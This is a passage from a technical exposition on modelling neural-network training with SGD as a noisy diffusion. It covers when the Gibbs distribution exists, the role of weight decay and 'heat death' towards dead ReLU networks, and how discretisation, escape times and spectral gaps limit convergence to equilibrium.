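The output can settle into a stable distribution even though the weights cannot. Let p = uv and a = ½ log|u/v|. A small area du dv equals dp da, and the loss depends only on p. The volume is infinite only in the direction of a, which doesn't affect the output. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that under isotropic noise without weight decay, the distribution of p approaches the density proportional to exp(−(p − 1)²/(2T)). Their theorem covers diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of the output is a product of separate weights, with a convex loss that tends to infinity with the magnitude of the coefficients.

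The theorem guarantees only slow convergence, with an error of order 1/√(log t). But in 512 simulated runs with two such products at T = 0.2, the distributions changed little between t = 1,000 and t = 10,000. The theorem also shows that after a long time t, the distribution of the weights themselves is close to the Gibbs distribution with weight decay of strength 1/(2t).

Every ReLU network has the rescaling symmetry seen earlier for a single neuron. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the network's output. In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network. The output changed by about 10⁻¹⁷ on average, which is rounding error.

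This symmetry makes Z infinite for any data loss. Doubling one neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones maps the set of weight vectors whose incoming weights have a length between 1 and 2 to the set where that length is between 2 and 4, without changing the losses. If the neuron has n incoming and k outgoing weights, the map multiplies volume by 2 to the power n − k, which is 2⁷⁷⁴ for a neuron with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. When n is at least k, each further doubling gives a new set that contributes at least as much to Z as the one before. When n is smaller than k, the same is true of repeatedly halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones.

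Terin proposes a penalty on the squared difference between the logarithms of the incoming and outgoing lengths. Along a rescaling direction, exp(−penalty/T) is a Gaussian in log c, so the integral in that direction becomes finite. The penalty does not constrain the overall size of the weights, so it does not fix the other failures described below. In small regression experiments, it kept gradient descent stable at a learning rate where training was otherwise unstable, but it barely changed the validation error at best. SGD's noise can also favour particular points along the symmetry, an effect that isotropic noise does not capture.

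### Separable data, normalisation layers and dead neurons

Logistic loss can violate the growth conditions even for a linear classifier. If every example has x = 1 and the label +1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−w)), which tends to zero as w grows. The density exp(−L/T) then tends to 1, so its integral Z is infinite. This happens whenever the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. If instead 10% of the labels are −1, the loss grows like 0.9|w| as w → −∞ and like 0.1w as w → +∞. Z is then finite, but the loss is still not dissipative.

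A few contradictory labels may not make Z finite for a large network, which can often fit them too. In a bias-free ReLU network, multiplying all weights by c > 1 leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged. The weights that classify all training examples correctly therefore form a cone with infinite volume. The two-class loss is below log 2 throughout this cone, so Z is infinite.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They rescale their inputs to a fixed variance, so the length of the weights just before them has essentially no effect on the loss. Let w be those weights. The volume within radius R grows as R to the power d, while the loss depends only on direction. The gradient g of each mini-batch is perpendicular to w, so an SGD step gives

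|wₖ₊₁|² = |wₖ|² + η²|g|².

Without weight decay, the length therefore never decreases. This holds for actual SGD and does not require isotropic noise or a small learning rate.

ReLU networks also have dead regions. Suppose the output is u·max(0, vx), again with x = 1 and target 1. When v is negative, the output is zero and the loss is 1/2 for any u. At T = 0.005, the density in this half-plane is e¹⁰⁰ times lower than at the minimum. But within distance R of the origin, the area of the half-plane grows as R², while the contribution of the valley uv = 1 grows only as log R.

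In a deeper network, a whole layer can be dead. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if the next hidden layer has only negative weights and no biases, it outputs zero for every input. All the weights in the other layers can then take any value.

### What weight decay repairs

Write the loss with weight decay as L = ℓ + (γ/2)|w|², where ℓ is the data loss. If ℓ is non-negative, exp(−L/T) is at most exp(−γ|w|²/(2T)), so

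Z ≤ (2πT/γ)^(d/2).

Any positive γ therefore makes Z finite and the loss tend to infinity, which fixes all four failures. However, the penalty has to cover every weight. Practitioners sometimes exempt biases, but this makes Z infinite again, because a hidden neuron with a very negative bias outputs zero on all the training data, and making the bias even more negative does not change the loss.

Dissipativity needs more care, because the data loss could push the weights outwards faster than weight decay pulls them back. Raginsky and colleagues note that this cannot happen if the data loss is Lipschitz, meaning that its gradient is never longer than some constant G. In that case

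w·∇L ≥ γ|w|² − G|w| ≥ (γ/2)|w|² − G²/(2γ).

The last step holds because (√γ|w| − G/√γ)² ≥ 0, so the loss is dissipative with m = γ/2 and b = G²/(2γ). Noiseless descent then ends within about G/γ of the origin, a distance of 2,000 when G = 1 and γ = 0.0005.

Logistic regression on bounded data satisfies this condition, but networks with two or more layers generally do not. The gradient of (uv − 1)²/2, for example, grows roughly as the cube of the weights' size. Convexity would also be enough, because a convex non-negative ℓ satisfies w·∇ℓ ≥ −ℓ(0), but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

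Bias-free ReLU networks have another property that works. If the network has D layers of weights and output f, multiplying all weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c to the power D. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's identity,

w·∇f = D f.

For the squared loss (f − y)²/2, the chain rule then gives

w·∇ℓ = D f(f − y) ≥ −D y²/4,

with the minimum at f = y/2. For logistic loss with labels y = ±1, let z = yf. Then

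w·∇ℓ = −D z/(1 + eᶻ) ≥ −0.28 D.

For cross-entropy with K classes, −w·∇ℓ is D times the sum of the entropy of the predicted probabilities and the log-probability of the correct class. The entropy is at most log K and the log-probability is at most zero, so w·∇ℓ is at least −D log K.

The data loss can therefore push the weights outwards only to a limited extent, and any positive weight decay makes the total loss dissipative with m = γ. With ten layers, logistic loss and γ = 0.0005, b is 2.8 and the radius √(b/m) is about 75. This bound does not require the gradient to be bounded.

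### Weight decay without dissipativity

Adding an output bias breaks the argument. Take a single ReLU neuron with x = 1, target 0 and output uv + s, where u is the positive incoming weight, v the outgoing weight and s the bias. With squared loss,

w·∇ℓ = (uv + s)(2uv + s).

If s is positive and uv = −3s/4, this equals −s²/8. If u and v also have equal magnitude, weight decay adds γ(s² + 1.5s). For any γ below 1/8, the total tends to minus infinity as s grows, so the loss is not dissipative.

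Lovas, Lytras and colleagues (2021) give an example without a ReLU in *Taming neural networks with TUSLA*. Their network has one neuron and output w₂ arctan(w₁x + S), where the offset S is fixed. At x = 1 and target 0, the loss with weight decay is

L = w₂² arctan²(w₁ + S) + (γ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

Take S = −3 and w₁ = 2, so that the input to the arctangent is −1. Its value is then −π/4 and its slope is 1/2, which gives

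w·∇L = (γ + π²/8 − π/2)w₂² + 4γ ≈ (γ − 0.34)w₂² + 4γ.

For γ below 0.33, this tends to minus infinity as w₂ grows. A larger γ only requires a different offset.

The fixed offset is essential to this example. If S were also a trained weight, it would contribute its own term to w·∇ℓ. The sum would be

2w₂²[arctan²(h) + h arctan(h)/(1 + h²)], with h = w₁ + S,

which is never negative. Weight decay on all three weights would then make the loss dissipative.

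Even with S fixed, the loss is at least (γ/2)|w|², so Z is at most 2πT/γ. The Gibbs density therefore exists, and the free energy has a unique minimum. The same is true of the ReLU example with an output bias. In both cases, the theorem of Raginsky and colleagues no longer guarantees fast convergence, but the variational principle still holds.

Lovas and colleagues report that Langevin training with a fixed step size diverges in simulations of the arctangent network, and attribute this to the lack of dissipativity. Another likely cause is that the gradient grows faster than linearly, so a fixed step can overshoot. Noiseless descent in continuous time cannot diverge on this loss, because the loss would have to rise for the weights to diverge.

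The proposed fix is to penalise a higher power of |w|. The gradient of the data loss grows at most as some power q of |w|, so a penalty with a faster-growing gradient dominates it far from the origin. Under the general recipe, a network with two hidden layers needs a penalty of at least the tenth power. Such a penalty has huge gradients at large weights, so the proposed algorithm also shrinks the step there. Ordinary training uses neither this penalty nor this step-size adjustment.

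### Weak weight decay favours dead networks

Weight decay makes Z finite, but Portilheiro and colleagues show that for many ReLU networks, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the function that is zero everywhere as γ tends to zero. They call this "heat death". The limit is therefore a poor way to define the entropy effect of SGD for these networks.

With weight decay alone, the Gibbs distribution would be a Gaussian with variance T/γ for each weight. Let q be the share of this Gaussian for which the network outputs zero for every input. Multiplying all weights by a positive constant does not revive a dead network, so q does not depend on the variance. Including the data loss, the probability of a dead network is

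P(dead) = q exp(−ℓ(0)/T) / E[exp(−ℓ(√(T/γ) ξ)/T)],

where ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian weights and ℓ(0) is the loss of the zero function. As γ falls, the Gaussian spreads out and the outputs of live networks grow as (T/γ)^(D/2). Under squared loss, their loss grows without limit and their contribution to the denominator vanishes. Dead networks contribute q exp(−ℓ(0)/T) at every γ, so the probability tends to 1.

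The theorem requires q to be positive, the loss to be bounded below, and the loss of every nonzero function to tend to infinity as its output is scaled up. With squared loss on a finite training set, the weights concentrate on networks that output zero on the training inputs but not necessarily elsewhere.

Logistic loss on separable data is an exception, because scaling up a correct classifier reduces its loss to zero. As γ tends to zero, the outcome depends on whether the Gaussian share of networks that classify everything correctly exceeds the dead share q multiplied by exp(−(log 2)/T). At T = 0.001 this factor is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Dead networks can still dominate if correct classifiers are even rarer than that among random networks, as they could be for a large dataset with random labels.

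One experiment simulated isotropic noise at T = 0.2 in 512 runs of a bias-free ReLU network with two training examples. The network had 24 weights, in three hidden layers of three neurons each. Without weight decay, the share of dead networks rose towards 1 and the average loss increased. With weight decay between 0.003 and 0.1, the final share agreed with the Gibbs prediction. Training noise can therefore make a network worse as it approaches equilibrium, even while free energy falls.

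The temperature in this experiment is high. The zero function has a loss of 0.3125, so at T = 0.2 its density is only about five times lower than that of a perfect fit. At T = 0.005 it would be more than 10²⁷ times lower. In the one-neuron example, the probability of the dead half-plane also depends on temperature. For γ = 0.001, it is 89% at T = 0.2 and about 2 × 10⁻⁴² at T = 0.005. For γ = 0.01, it is 59% at T = 0.2.

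With more weights, dead networks can win at lower temperatures. The comparison resembles the earlier one between a wide and a narrow basin, except that the curvature in the dead region is only γ. Suppose a live network fits the data perfectly and its loss has curvature 1 in k directions, which would be free if the network were dead. Ignoring q and the small penalty on the live weights, the dead region has the lower free energy when

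(kT/2) log(1/γ) > ℓ(0).

For T = 0.005, γ = 0.0005 and ℓ(0) = 0.5, this requires only k > 26. A network that fits the data with fewer live directions and leaves its other neurons dead could still be favoured. The estimate assumes gradient noise of variance 1 in every direction, even those with very weak or no mini-batch noise.

This result weakens the case for reading entropy as helpful regularisation. Maximising entropy favours functions that occupy more volume in weight space, and in these networks a useless function occupies the most. Portilheiro and colleagues describe the preference more favourably, as a bias towards simple functions whose outputs change little when the weights change. Such a bias helps when the true function is simple, but otherwise it can favour functions that fit the data poorly.

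They illustrate this with an experiment on linear networks, in which they trained the product of two 4 × 4 matrices towards the identity matrix at T = 0.2, with 2,048 runs and no weight decay. The smallest singular values of the product shifted towards zero, as their entropy formula predicted, even though all four singular values of the target are 1. For 2 × 2 matrices, ignoring the loss, the formula gives a product with singular values 1 and 0.1 about 2.4 times the weight of the identity. The diagonal networks described earlier do not have this bias.

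The limiting distribution also depends on the order of the limits. If the temperature tends to zero first and γ afterwards, the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting functions that need the smallest weights. For the product of two matrices, these are the best-fitting products with the smallest sum of singular values. The distribution then concentrates on dead networks only if the zero function fits as well as any other. At positive temperature, Portilheiro and colleagues note that the limiting entropy can depend on which penalty is taken to zero. They prefer the squared length because isotropic noise spreads the weights in a Gaussian, consistent with the equivalent weight decay of 1/(2t) for diagonal networks.

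### Boxes and spheres

Confining the weights to a bounded region, as Chaudhari and Soatto do, also makes Z finite without a growth condition. But the boundary must reflect the weights back into the region, and ordinary training has no such boundary.

The position of the walls can determine the answer. For the one-neuron ReLU example at T = 0.2, confining both weights to values between −R and R gives:

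| R | Probability that the neuron is dead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The loss, the data and the temperature are the same in every row. The box matters much less for the linear network with output uvx. The density of p = uv is proportional to exp(−(p − 1)²/(2T)) log(R²/|p|), and near p = 1 the logarithm becomes nearly constant in p as R grows.

Even if the box were so large that training never reached its walls, the walls would still determine the stationary distribution. In a flat direction at T = 0.005, the weights take about R²/(2T) units of time to spread over a distance R. For R = 10 this is 10,000 units, or 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. After a shorter run, the distribution of the weights depends on the starting point and the training time instead of on the box.

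Constraining the weights to a sphere works well for networks whose loss depends only on the direction of the weights. Fixing the length removes the infinite volume without excluding any function, and the Gibbs distribution over directions is the same for every radius. Weight decay gives the same distribution over directions, because length and direction are then independent and γ affects only the length.

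For SGD the radius still matters, because the gradient of such a loss shrinks as 1/|w|. The noise variance therefore falls as 1/|w|², and a larger sphere has a lower effective temperature. With weight decay instead of a fixed sphere, the length settles where the growth from each gradient step balances the decay, at approximately

|w|⁴ = ηG²/(2γ),

where G is now the typical size of a mini-batch gradient at |w| = 1. For η = 0.1, γ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the length is about 3.2. Changing γ therefore changes the noise as well as the length, a relationship that Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues study by analogy with an ideal gas.

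Without normalisation layers, the radius limits which functions the network can represent. A small sphere rules out large outputs, so it is itself a regulariser. On a very large sphere with squared loss, almost every live network has a huge loss, and dead networks again have nearly all the probability. The radius, the box and γ are choices separate from the data loss, so the regularisation they produce is partly explicit.

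## Smoothness, step size and the time needed to reach equilibrium

With weight decay on every weight, the free energy of a neural network has a unique minimiser. SGD reaches it only if the diffusion describes the discrete updates well and training lasts long enough for the weights to spread out. Both conditions depend on how smooth the loss is.

### Where the argument needs smoothness

If the loss is smooth, in the sense that its gradient is Lipschitz, the diffusion with isotropic noise has exactly one solution for all time. If the gradient grows faster than linearly, the weights may reach infinity in a finite time. On the loss −w⁴/4, noiseless descent from w = 1 reaches infinity at t = 1/2. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, point out that a vanishing probability flow under the Gibbs density does not rule out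 such an explosion, and prove separately that it cannot happen in their model, which includes weight decay.

The proofs that free energy falls and that only the Gibbs density is stationary also use integration by parts. This requires L to have a second derivative, or some way to handle the points where it does not.

Approximating SGD by the diffusion also requires a smooth loss. SGD uses one gradient for a whole step, while in the diffusion the gradient changes as the weights move. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant M, it changes over a step by at most M times the distance the weights move, and the approximation proofs rely on bounds of this kind.

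### Two trainable layers break the Lipschitz condition

The loss (uv − 1)²/2 from the previous section comes from a two-layer network with one weight per layer. Its curvature in the direction of u is v², which is unbounded, so its gradient is not Lipschitz. At v = 100, moving u by 0.01 changes the gradient by at least 100. Logistic loss has the same problem, since log(1 + exp(−uv)) has curvature v²/4 in the direction of u at u = 0. Weight decay makes the squared loss dissipative, but it only adds γ to the curvature, so the gradient is still not Lipschitz.

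The condition can hold if only one layer is trainable. For example, if the output is u tanh(vx) and the outer weight u is fixed, the squared loss has bounded curvature.

Wang and Gu (2025), in *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More*, write that neural network training rarely satisfies the Lipschitz condition. They replace the constant M with a polynomial in the sizes of the weights. This weaker condition holds for networks built from polynomials, tanh, softmax and several other smooth functions, including many transformer networks. But their convergence proof covers gradient descent without noise, so it gives no result about a stationary distribution.

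At a minimum of (uv − 1)²/2, the largest curvature is u² + v², which grows without bound along the valley uv = 1. So with a step size of η = 0.1, SGD can stay only near minima where u² + v² is below 20, whereas the diffusion can drift along the entire valley.

### Kinks and normalisation layers

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, but in continuous time these kinks do little harm to the variational argument. The Gibbs density remains stationary because it is continuous across each kink and because drift and noise still cancel on either side. Integration by parts also works on each side separately, and the boundary terms cancel because ψ and the flow of probability are both continuous across the kink.

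Kinks can do more harm to the diffusion approximation. Take a neuron with output max(0, wx), trained on x = 1 and x = −1 with target −1 for both. The output is never negative, so the best choice is w = 0, where the average loss has a V-shaped minimum with slopes of ±1/2. At η = 0.1 and B = 128, the diffusion approximation gives w a standard deviation of about 0.0003. But a typical SGD step moves w by about 0.05, so w jumps back and forth across the kink with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In a larger network with N examples, the kinks usually lie in different places and each changes the average gradient by an amount proportional to 1/N, so the average loss is closer to smooth.

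With normalisation layers, the gradient scales as 1/|w| and the curvature as 1/|w|². Li, Wang and Yu's *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* therefore describes the loss as unboundedly sharp near the origin.

Normal training keeps the weights away from the origin. When |w| reaches the length at which gradient steps and weight decay balance, the effective step size η/|w|² is √(2ηγ)/G, where G is the typical gradient size at |w| = 1. For η = 0.1, γ = 0.0005 and G = 1, this step size is 0.01. SGD can therefore remain stable at curvatures of up to about 200, measured at |w| = 1.

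### A quartic loss on which the algorithm has no stationary distribution

The loss L = w⁴/4 shows how far the diffusion and the discrete algorithm can differ. Suppose training adds Gaussian noise to each gradient step:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηwₖ³ + √(2ηT) ξₖ,

where ξₖ is a standard Gaussian. The loss is smooth, convex and dissipative. The Gibbs density, proportional to exp(−w⁴/(4T)), exists at every temperature, and the diffusion converges to it. The discrete algorithm, however, has no stationary distribution at any learning rate.

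Without noise, a step multiplies w by 1 − ηw². This factor is below −1 once w² exceeds 2/η, which for η = 0.1 means |w| above about 4.47. From w = 5, the next values are −7.5, about 35 and about −4,100. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so from any point a run has some chance of landing far beyond 4.47 and never coming back. A run that comes back faces the same risk again, so every run eventually diverges.

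At T = 0.005, crossing the threshold would take longer than any practical run, because each push has a standard deviation of only 0.03. At T = 5 the standard deviation is 1, and a push of 3.3 from w = 1.83 is enough to cross it. A smaller learning rate η moves the threshold, √(2/η), further out but does not remove it. Clipping large gradients, a common practice, restores a stationary distribution because it limits how far a step can overshoot.

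Mini-batch noise from a finite dataset is bounded at each w, so SGD that starts near zero may never reach the threshold. But a run that starts beyond it can diverge even without noise. The two-layer network behaves the same way. At η = 0.1, noiseless steps take u = v from 5 to −7 and then to about 27.

### What the diffusion theorems prove

The approximation theorems cover only a fixed time t, and the constant in their error bound grows with t. Errors can compound because nearby paths separate exponentially where the loss curves downwards. Raginsky and colleagues cite earlier bounds on the Wasserstein distance that grow like η eᵗ, where the factor eᵗ is about 500 million at t = 20.

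A bound for SGD with added Gaussian noise grows much more slowly, assuming a dissipative loss and a Lipschitz gradient. It is the sum of a term proportional to t η^(1/4) and a term for mini-batch noise. Even so, keeping t η^(1/4) below 1 at t = 100 requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants.

The proof first takes t large enough for the diffusion to come close to equilibrium, and then η small enough for the algorithm to follow the diffusion. This works because the temperature of the added noise doesn't depend on η. In ordinary SGD, lowering η also lowers T. If barriers separate the basins, the required t then keeps growing as η shrinks, so a t fixed in advance eventually becomes too small.

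Mini-batch noise enters their bound only as a source of error, and they suggest a batch size of at least 1/η to control it. With their accuracy parameter set to 0.1, η must be below about 0.0000036 and the batch must contain at least 280,000 examples, over five times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set. SGD may follow the diffusion even when these sufficient conditions fail, but the theorem does not show that it does.

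### Tests at realistic learning rates

*On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) tests the approximation by simulating the diffusion efficiently. The method divides the learning rate by a whole number l and combines two mini-batch gradients so that the noise covariance becomes l times as large. This keeps the noise per unit of time the same, and the updates converge to the diffusion as l grows. The simulations gave training and test results similar to those of ordinary SGD on common image classifiers. This is good evidence that the diffusion can describe learning curves, although two algorithms can reach the same accuracy with different distributions over weights.

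Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, start from the discrete update instead and derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights. For full-batch training on a quadratic loss with curvature h, their equation changes the variance v at the rate

h(ηh − 2)v.

The diffusion contributes −2hv to the rate of change of the variance v, which is negative at every learning rate. Discrete SGD adds ηh²v, from the part of (1 − ηh)² that the continuous model dropped in the first worked example. This term makes the variance grow when h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 at η = 0.1. The threshold is lower if curvature varies between batches, falling to 16 when the standard deviation of the curvature is half its mean.

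The missing term also matters below the threshold. At ηh = 1.9, SGD's variance is 20 times the diffusion's prediction, by the earlier formula for the discrete variance. Real networks can reach such values because full-batch gradient descent often raises the largest curvature until it stays near 2/η, a pattern called the edge of stability.

In Schmid and Murray's equations, the mean of the weights descends L + ½ tr(CH), where C is their covariance and H the Hessian. When the sharpest curvature rises above 2/η, the variance in that direction grows and pushes the mean towards flatter regions. This also happens without mini-batch noise, provided the runs start with some spread. It is another form of implicit regularisation that does not depend on entropy.

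The equations were tested on a linear network with eight weights, using 800 runs, and on a small classifier that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. For the linear network, they predicted the learning curve much better than noiseless descent did when η was large and batches were small. For the classifier, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the value measured across 256 runs of 200 steps at low and moderate noise. The predictions failed when strong noise made the distribution of the weights far from Gaussian.

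These tests used noiseless descent as the comparison, so they do not show how much the equations improve on the diffusion. But Schmid and Murray cite earlier work in which diffusion models failed to stabilise where SGD does. Their results are compatible with those of Li, Malladi and Arora if ηh is small in most directions and close to 2 in only a few.

### Escape times and the spectral gap

Even if the diffusion were exact, its distribution would become stationary only after the weights had moved between basins often enough for each basin's share of the probability to settle. With isotropic noise, escape times grow as exp(barrier/T). For a barrier of 0.1 at η = 0.1:

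| Batch size | T | Barrier/T | exp(barrier/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 16 | 9 million |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 64 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 128 | 0.00039 | 256 | 10¹¹¹ |

At a batch size of 128, no run would ever leave the basin. These figures assume gradient noise of variance 1. If the variance towards the barrier is 100, as it might be in a steep direction, the exponent falls from 256 to 2.56 and escape is quick, whereas a variance of 0.01 raises it to 25,600. Barriers can also be very low. *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems* (Galatolo and Chrétien, 2026) cites studies in which low-loss paths often connect independently trained networks.

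The spectral gap turns this reasoning into a bound on convergence. It is the smallest value of

κ = E|∇f|² / Var(f)

over all smooth, non-constant functions f of the weights, with both averages taken under the Gibbs distribution. The diffusion approaches equilibrium at rate Tκ. For a quadratic loss, κ = h/T and the rate is h, as expected. For two basins, choose an f that is 0 in one, 1 in the other and changes only near the barrier. Its variance is substantial, but its gradient is nonzero only where the density is exponentially small, so κ is tiny.

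For a dissipative loss with a Lipschitz gradient in d dimensions, Raginsky and colleagues show that κ is positive and that 1/κ is at most of order

(1 + dT) exp(C(1/T + d)),

where C hides constants and logarithmic factors. They call this estimate very conservative. The exponential dependence on 1/T is unavoidable when the loss has several minima, but the dependence on d is not. They show that it disappears for a smoothed loss closely related to Entropy-SGD, where the exponent is 4γR²/T for smoothing strength γ and a region of radius R. With γ = 1, R = 0.1 and T = 0.00039, however, this exponent is still about 100.

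One proposal for controlling the error on new data is to use a temperature of order 1/log N. For N = 50,000 examples, this is about 0.09, over 200 times the temperature at η = 0.1 and B = 128. Even at this temperature, the number of steps in the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of weights.

Even at equilibrium, a single run may also fail to explore the whole distribution. Galatolo and Chrétien study idealised models of SGD that are dissipative and have a unique stationary distribution. If a run starts from that distribution, the mean time to reach a small target is about 1/p steps, where p is the target's stationary probability. The waiting time is approximately exponential, so for p = 10⁻⁶ about 37% of runs would not have reached the target after a million steps. The noise in these models must have a smooth density, which excludes true mini-batch noise because a finite dataset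 has only finitely many batches.

### Fast equilibrium in normalised networks

Networks with normalisation layers and weight decay may come close to equilibrium much sooner. Under the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture, the distribution of their outputs settles in about 1/(ηγ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through 50,000 examples at a batch size of 128.

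Li and colleagues prove part of the conjecture for discrete SGD as well as for the diffusion. They assume that the minima form a connected set, so the weights can move through it without crossing a barrier. Weight decay speeds up this movement by keeping the norm of the weights small and the gradients large. Without it, the weights follow the same limiting dynamics but take exponentially longer. If γ = η, a movement that takes 2 units of rescaled time with weight decay takes about 745 units without it.

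The proof needs several further conditions:

- Each example's loss is scale-invariant and has four continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU.
- The set of minima has a regular shape, its unit-length part is compact, and the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on it.
- The noise acts in every direction along the unit-length part of this set. Mini-batch noise violates this at a perfect fit, where it vanishes.
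- Training starts close enough to the set for noiseless descent to reach it.
- The product ηγ tends to zero while η/γ stays bounded. At η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005 this ratio is already 200, so the limit may be a poor guide to practical settings.

The theorem also does not establish how long the limiting process itself takes to mix. For isolated minima, earlier work by Wang and Wang, which Li and colleagues discuss, gives a time of order 1/(ηγ) to spread within a basin but an exponential time to move between basins.

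Li and colleagues trained a normalised linear model whose unit-length minima form a circle. They used 60 runs at each of three learning rates, and the runs spread around the circle at about the predicted speed. They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and γ = 0.0005. Its accuracy and the length of its weights levelled off within 100 epochs. They then lowered the learning rate to 0.001 at different times and trained for another 1,000 epochs. Final test accuracy was significantly higher when they lowered the rate well after epoch 100, so the weights were still changing in a way not visible in the training curves.

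This supports the idea that the weights move slowly among good solutions, but their equilibrium distribution need not be a Gibbs distribution for the loss. As in the valleys of constant loss discussed earlier, the shape of the noise and the curvature around the minima determine where the weights spend their time.

### Runs that freeze before equilibrium

In other networks, movement between basins may stop early in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on MNIST with η = 0.05 and B = 50. At a series of checkpoints, they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which descends into the current basin without further noise. Without mini-batch noise in the original run, every checkpoint would have led to the same endpoint.

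Early checkpoints led to different endpoints, while later ones led to networks that misclassified nearly the same test images. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the point after which all endpoints remain similar. At most settings, this was no later than when the network first classified every training example correctly.

The repeated experiment used learning rates (η) from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes (B) from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. Runs with a larger η/B froze later, with time measured as the number of steps times η, and ended in flatter valleys on average. Test accuracy varied little because the task was easy.

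To explain this, they built a model with two valleys of equal depth and noise proportional to the Hessian. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise, and the barrier between them grows. Eventually the weights can no longer cross it.

In this model, stronger noise weakens the equilibrium preference for the flat valley at a fixed stage of training, but strengthens the preference in the final outcome. In the earlier example with Hessian-shaped noise and curvatures of 1 and 4, doubling T from 0.001 to 0.002 reduces the flat basin's equilibrium advantage from 13 million to about 7,000. The final preference is stronger because the noise keeps the weights mobile until a later stage, when the equilibrium favours the flat valley more. If one valley is four times as flat as the other, the approximate formula implies that doubling the noise multiplies the final odds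 in favour of the flat valley by about 2.8.

A free-energy calculation at fixed η and B would miss this effect, because the outcome depends on when the run froze. The weights could still reach a local equilibrium inside the valley where they end up. The experiments mainly used one small network on MNIST, with an additional test on a convolutional network and CIFAR-10, so freezing may work differently in large networks. Freezing need not conflict with fast equilibrium, since weights that cannot cross a barrier can still move along a connected set of minima.

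### Langevin theorems for actual networks

The strongest convergence results for actual networks concern Langevin training, which adds isotropic Gaussian noise to full gradients. *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* (Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee, 2025) proves that a discrete version comes as close as desired to the Gibbs distribution if the step is small enough. The proof covers two-layer networks of any width and any bounded training data. However, it requires a fixed outer layer, which keeps the gradient Lipschitz, and a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh, which excludes ReLU.

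They also require weight decay above a threshold. For squared loss and tanh, the threshold is 2b²|a|², where b bounds the length of the inputs and a is the vector of outer weights. In their regression experiment, b = 1/2 and |a| = 2, so the threshold is 2, which is 4,000 times the common value of 0.0005.

The target in that experiment was 2 sin(πx) for x between −1/2 and 1/2. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 2 on this target, and the trained networks reached only about 1.5. Kumar and colleagues argue that the penalty does not dominate training, because noisy labels change the final loss, but the penalty still prevented a close fit.

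The number of steps depends on the Poincaré constant, which is the inverse of the spectral gap κ. Kumar and colleagues show that this constant is finite but do not bound it, and they describe bounding it as a very challenging open problem. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence, but the time needed could be exponential in the number of weights.

In the lazy regime, the network's output is multiplied by a large factor, so the network can fit the data while its weights stay close to their starting values. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) studies a continuous model of this regime, with noise that depends on the weights and vanishes at a minimiser. The expected excess loss falls exponentially for as long as the weights stay near their starting values. If the factor is large enough, they stay there indefinitely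 with high probability.

The theorem requires smooth activations, a loss that is strongly convex in the outputs, and a limit on the combined effect of noise and curvature. It also requires the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares the gradients of the network's outputs on different examples, to be positive definite at the start of training. This means that the network can adjust its outputs on all examples independently. Under these conditions, training converges to a minimiser of the loss rather than to a Gibbs distribution. The noise disappears at the minimiser, so the weights keep no spread that would increase an entropy term.

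Tsipory and colleagues go beyond the lazy regime with an argument based on the second law of thermodynamics. Their continuous model has isotropic noise, and its weight decay matches the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights. As in the earlier temperature bound, the distribution can then move only a limited distance from where it started. They use a stronger measure of distance than the KL divergence, so an event that is sufficiently unlikely at the start remains unlikely at every later time.

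One version of their inequality implies that if an event has probability p at the start, its probability at any later time is at most

(E exp(2L/T))^(1/4) · √p,

where the average is over the initial weights. If every initial loss is 0.5 and T = 0.001, the first factor is e²⁵⁰, so p must be far below e⁻⁵⁰⁰ for the bound to be useful. Very wide networks can meet this requirement. The relevant event is that the neural tangent kernel becomes nearly singular, and its initial probability falls exponentially with width.

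Tsipory and colleagues conclude that the expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor that depends on width and temperature. The theorem covers deep networks without biases, with a single output and squared loss. The activations must be smooth, and bounded at least in the last hidden layer. The inputs must have equal lengths and be sufficiently distinct, and the labels must be bounded.

The temperature T must be at most of order 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, and the width must be at least of order N/T, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that measures how distinct the inputs are. For 1,000 examples at T = 0.001, this suggests tens of millions of neurons per layer if the hidden constants are near 1.

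The time to reach the Gibbs distribution typically grows exponentially as the temperature T falls. Tsipory and colleagues avoid this slow mixing by bounding the loss directly, and the exponent in their bound does not depend on T. Noisy training can therefore reach a low loss long before its distribution over weights is close to the one that minimises free energy.

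## Noise that loses rank or vanishes at a perfect fit

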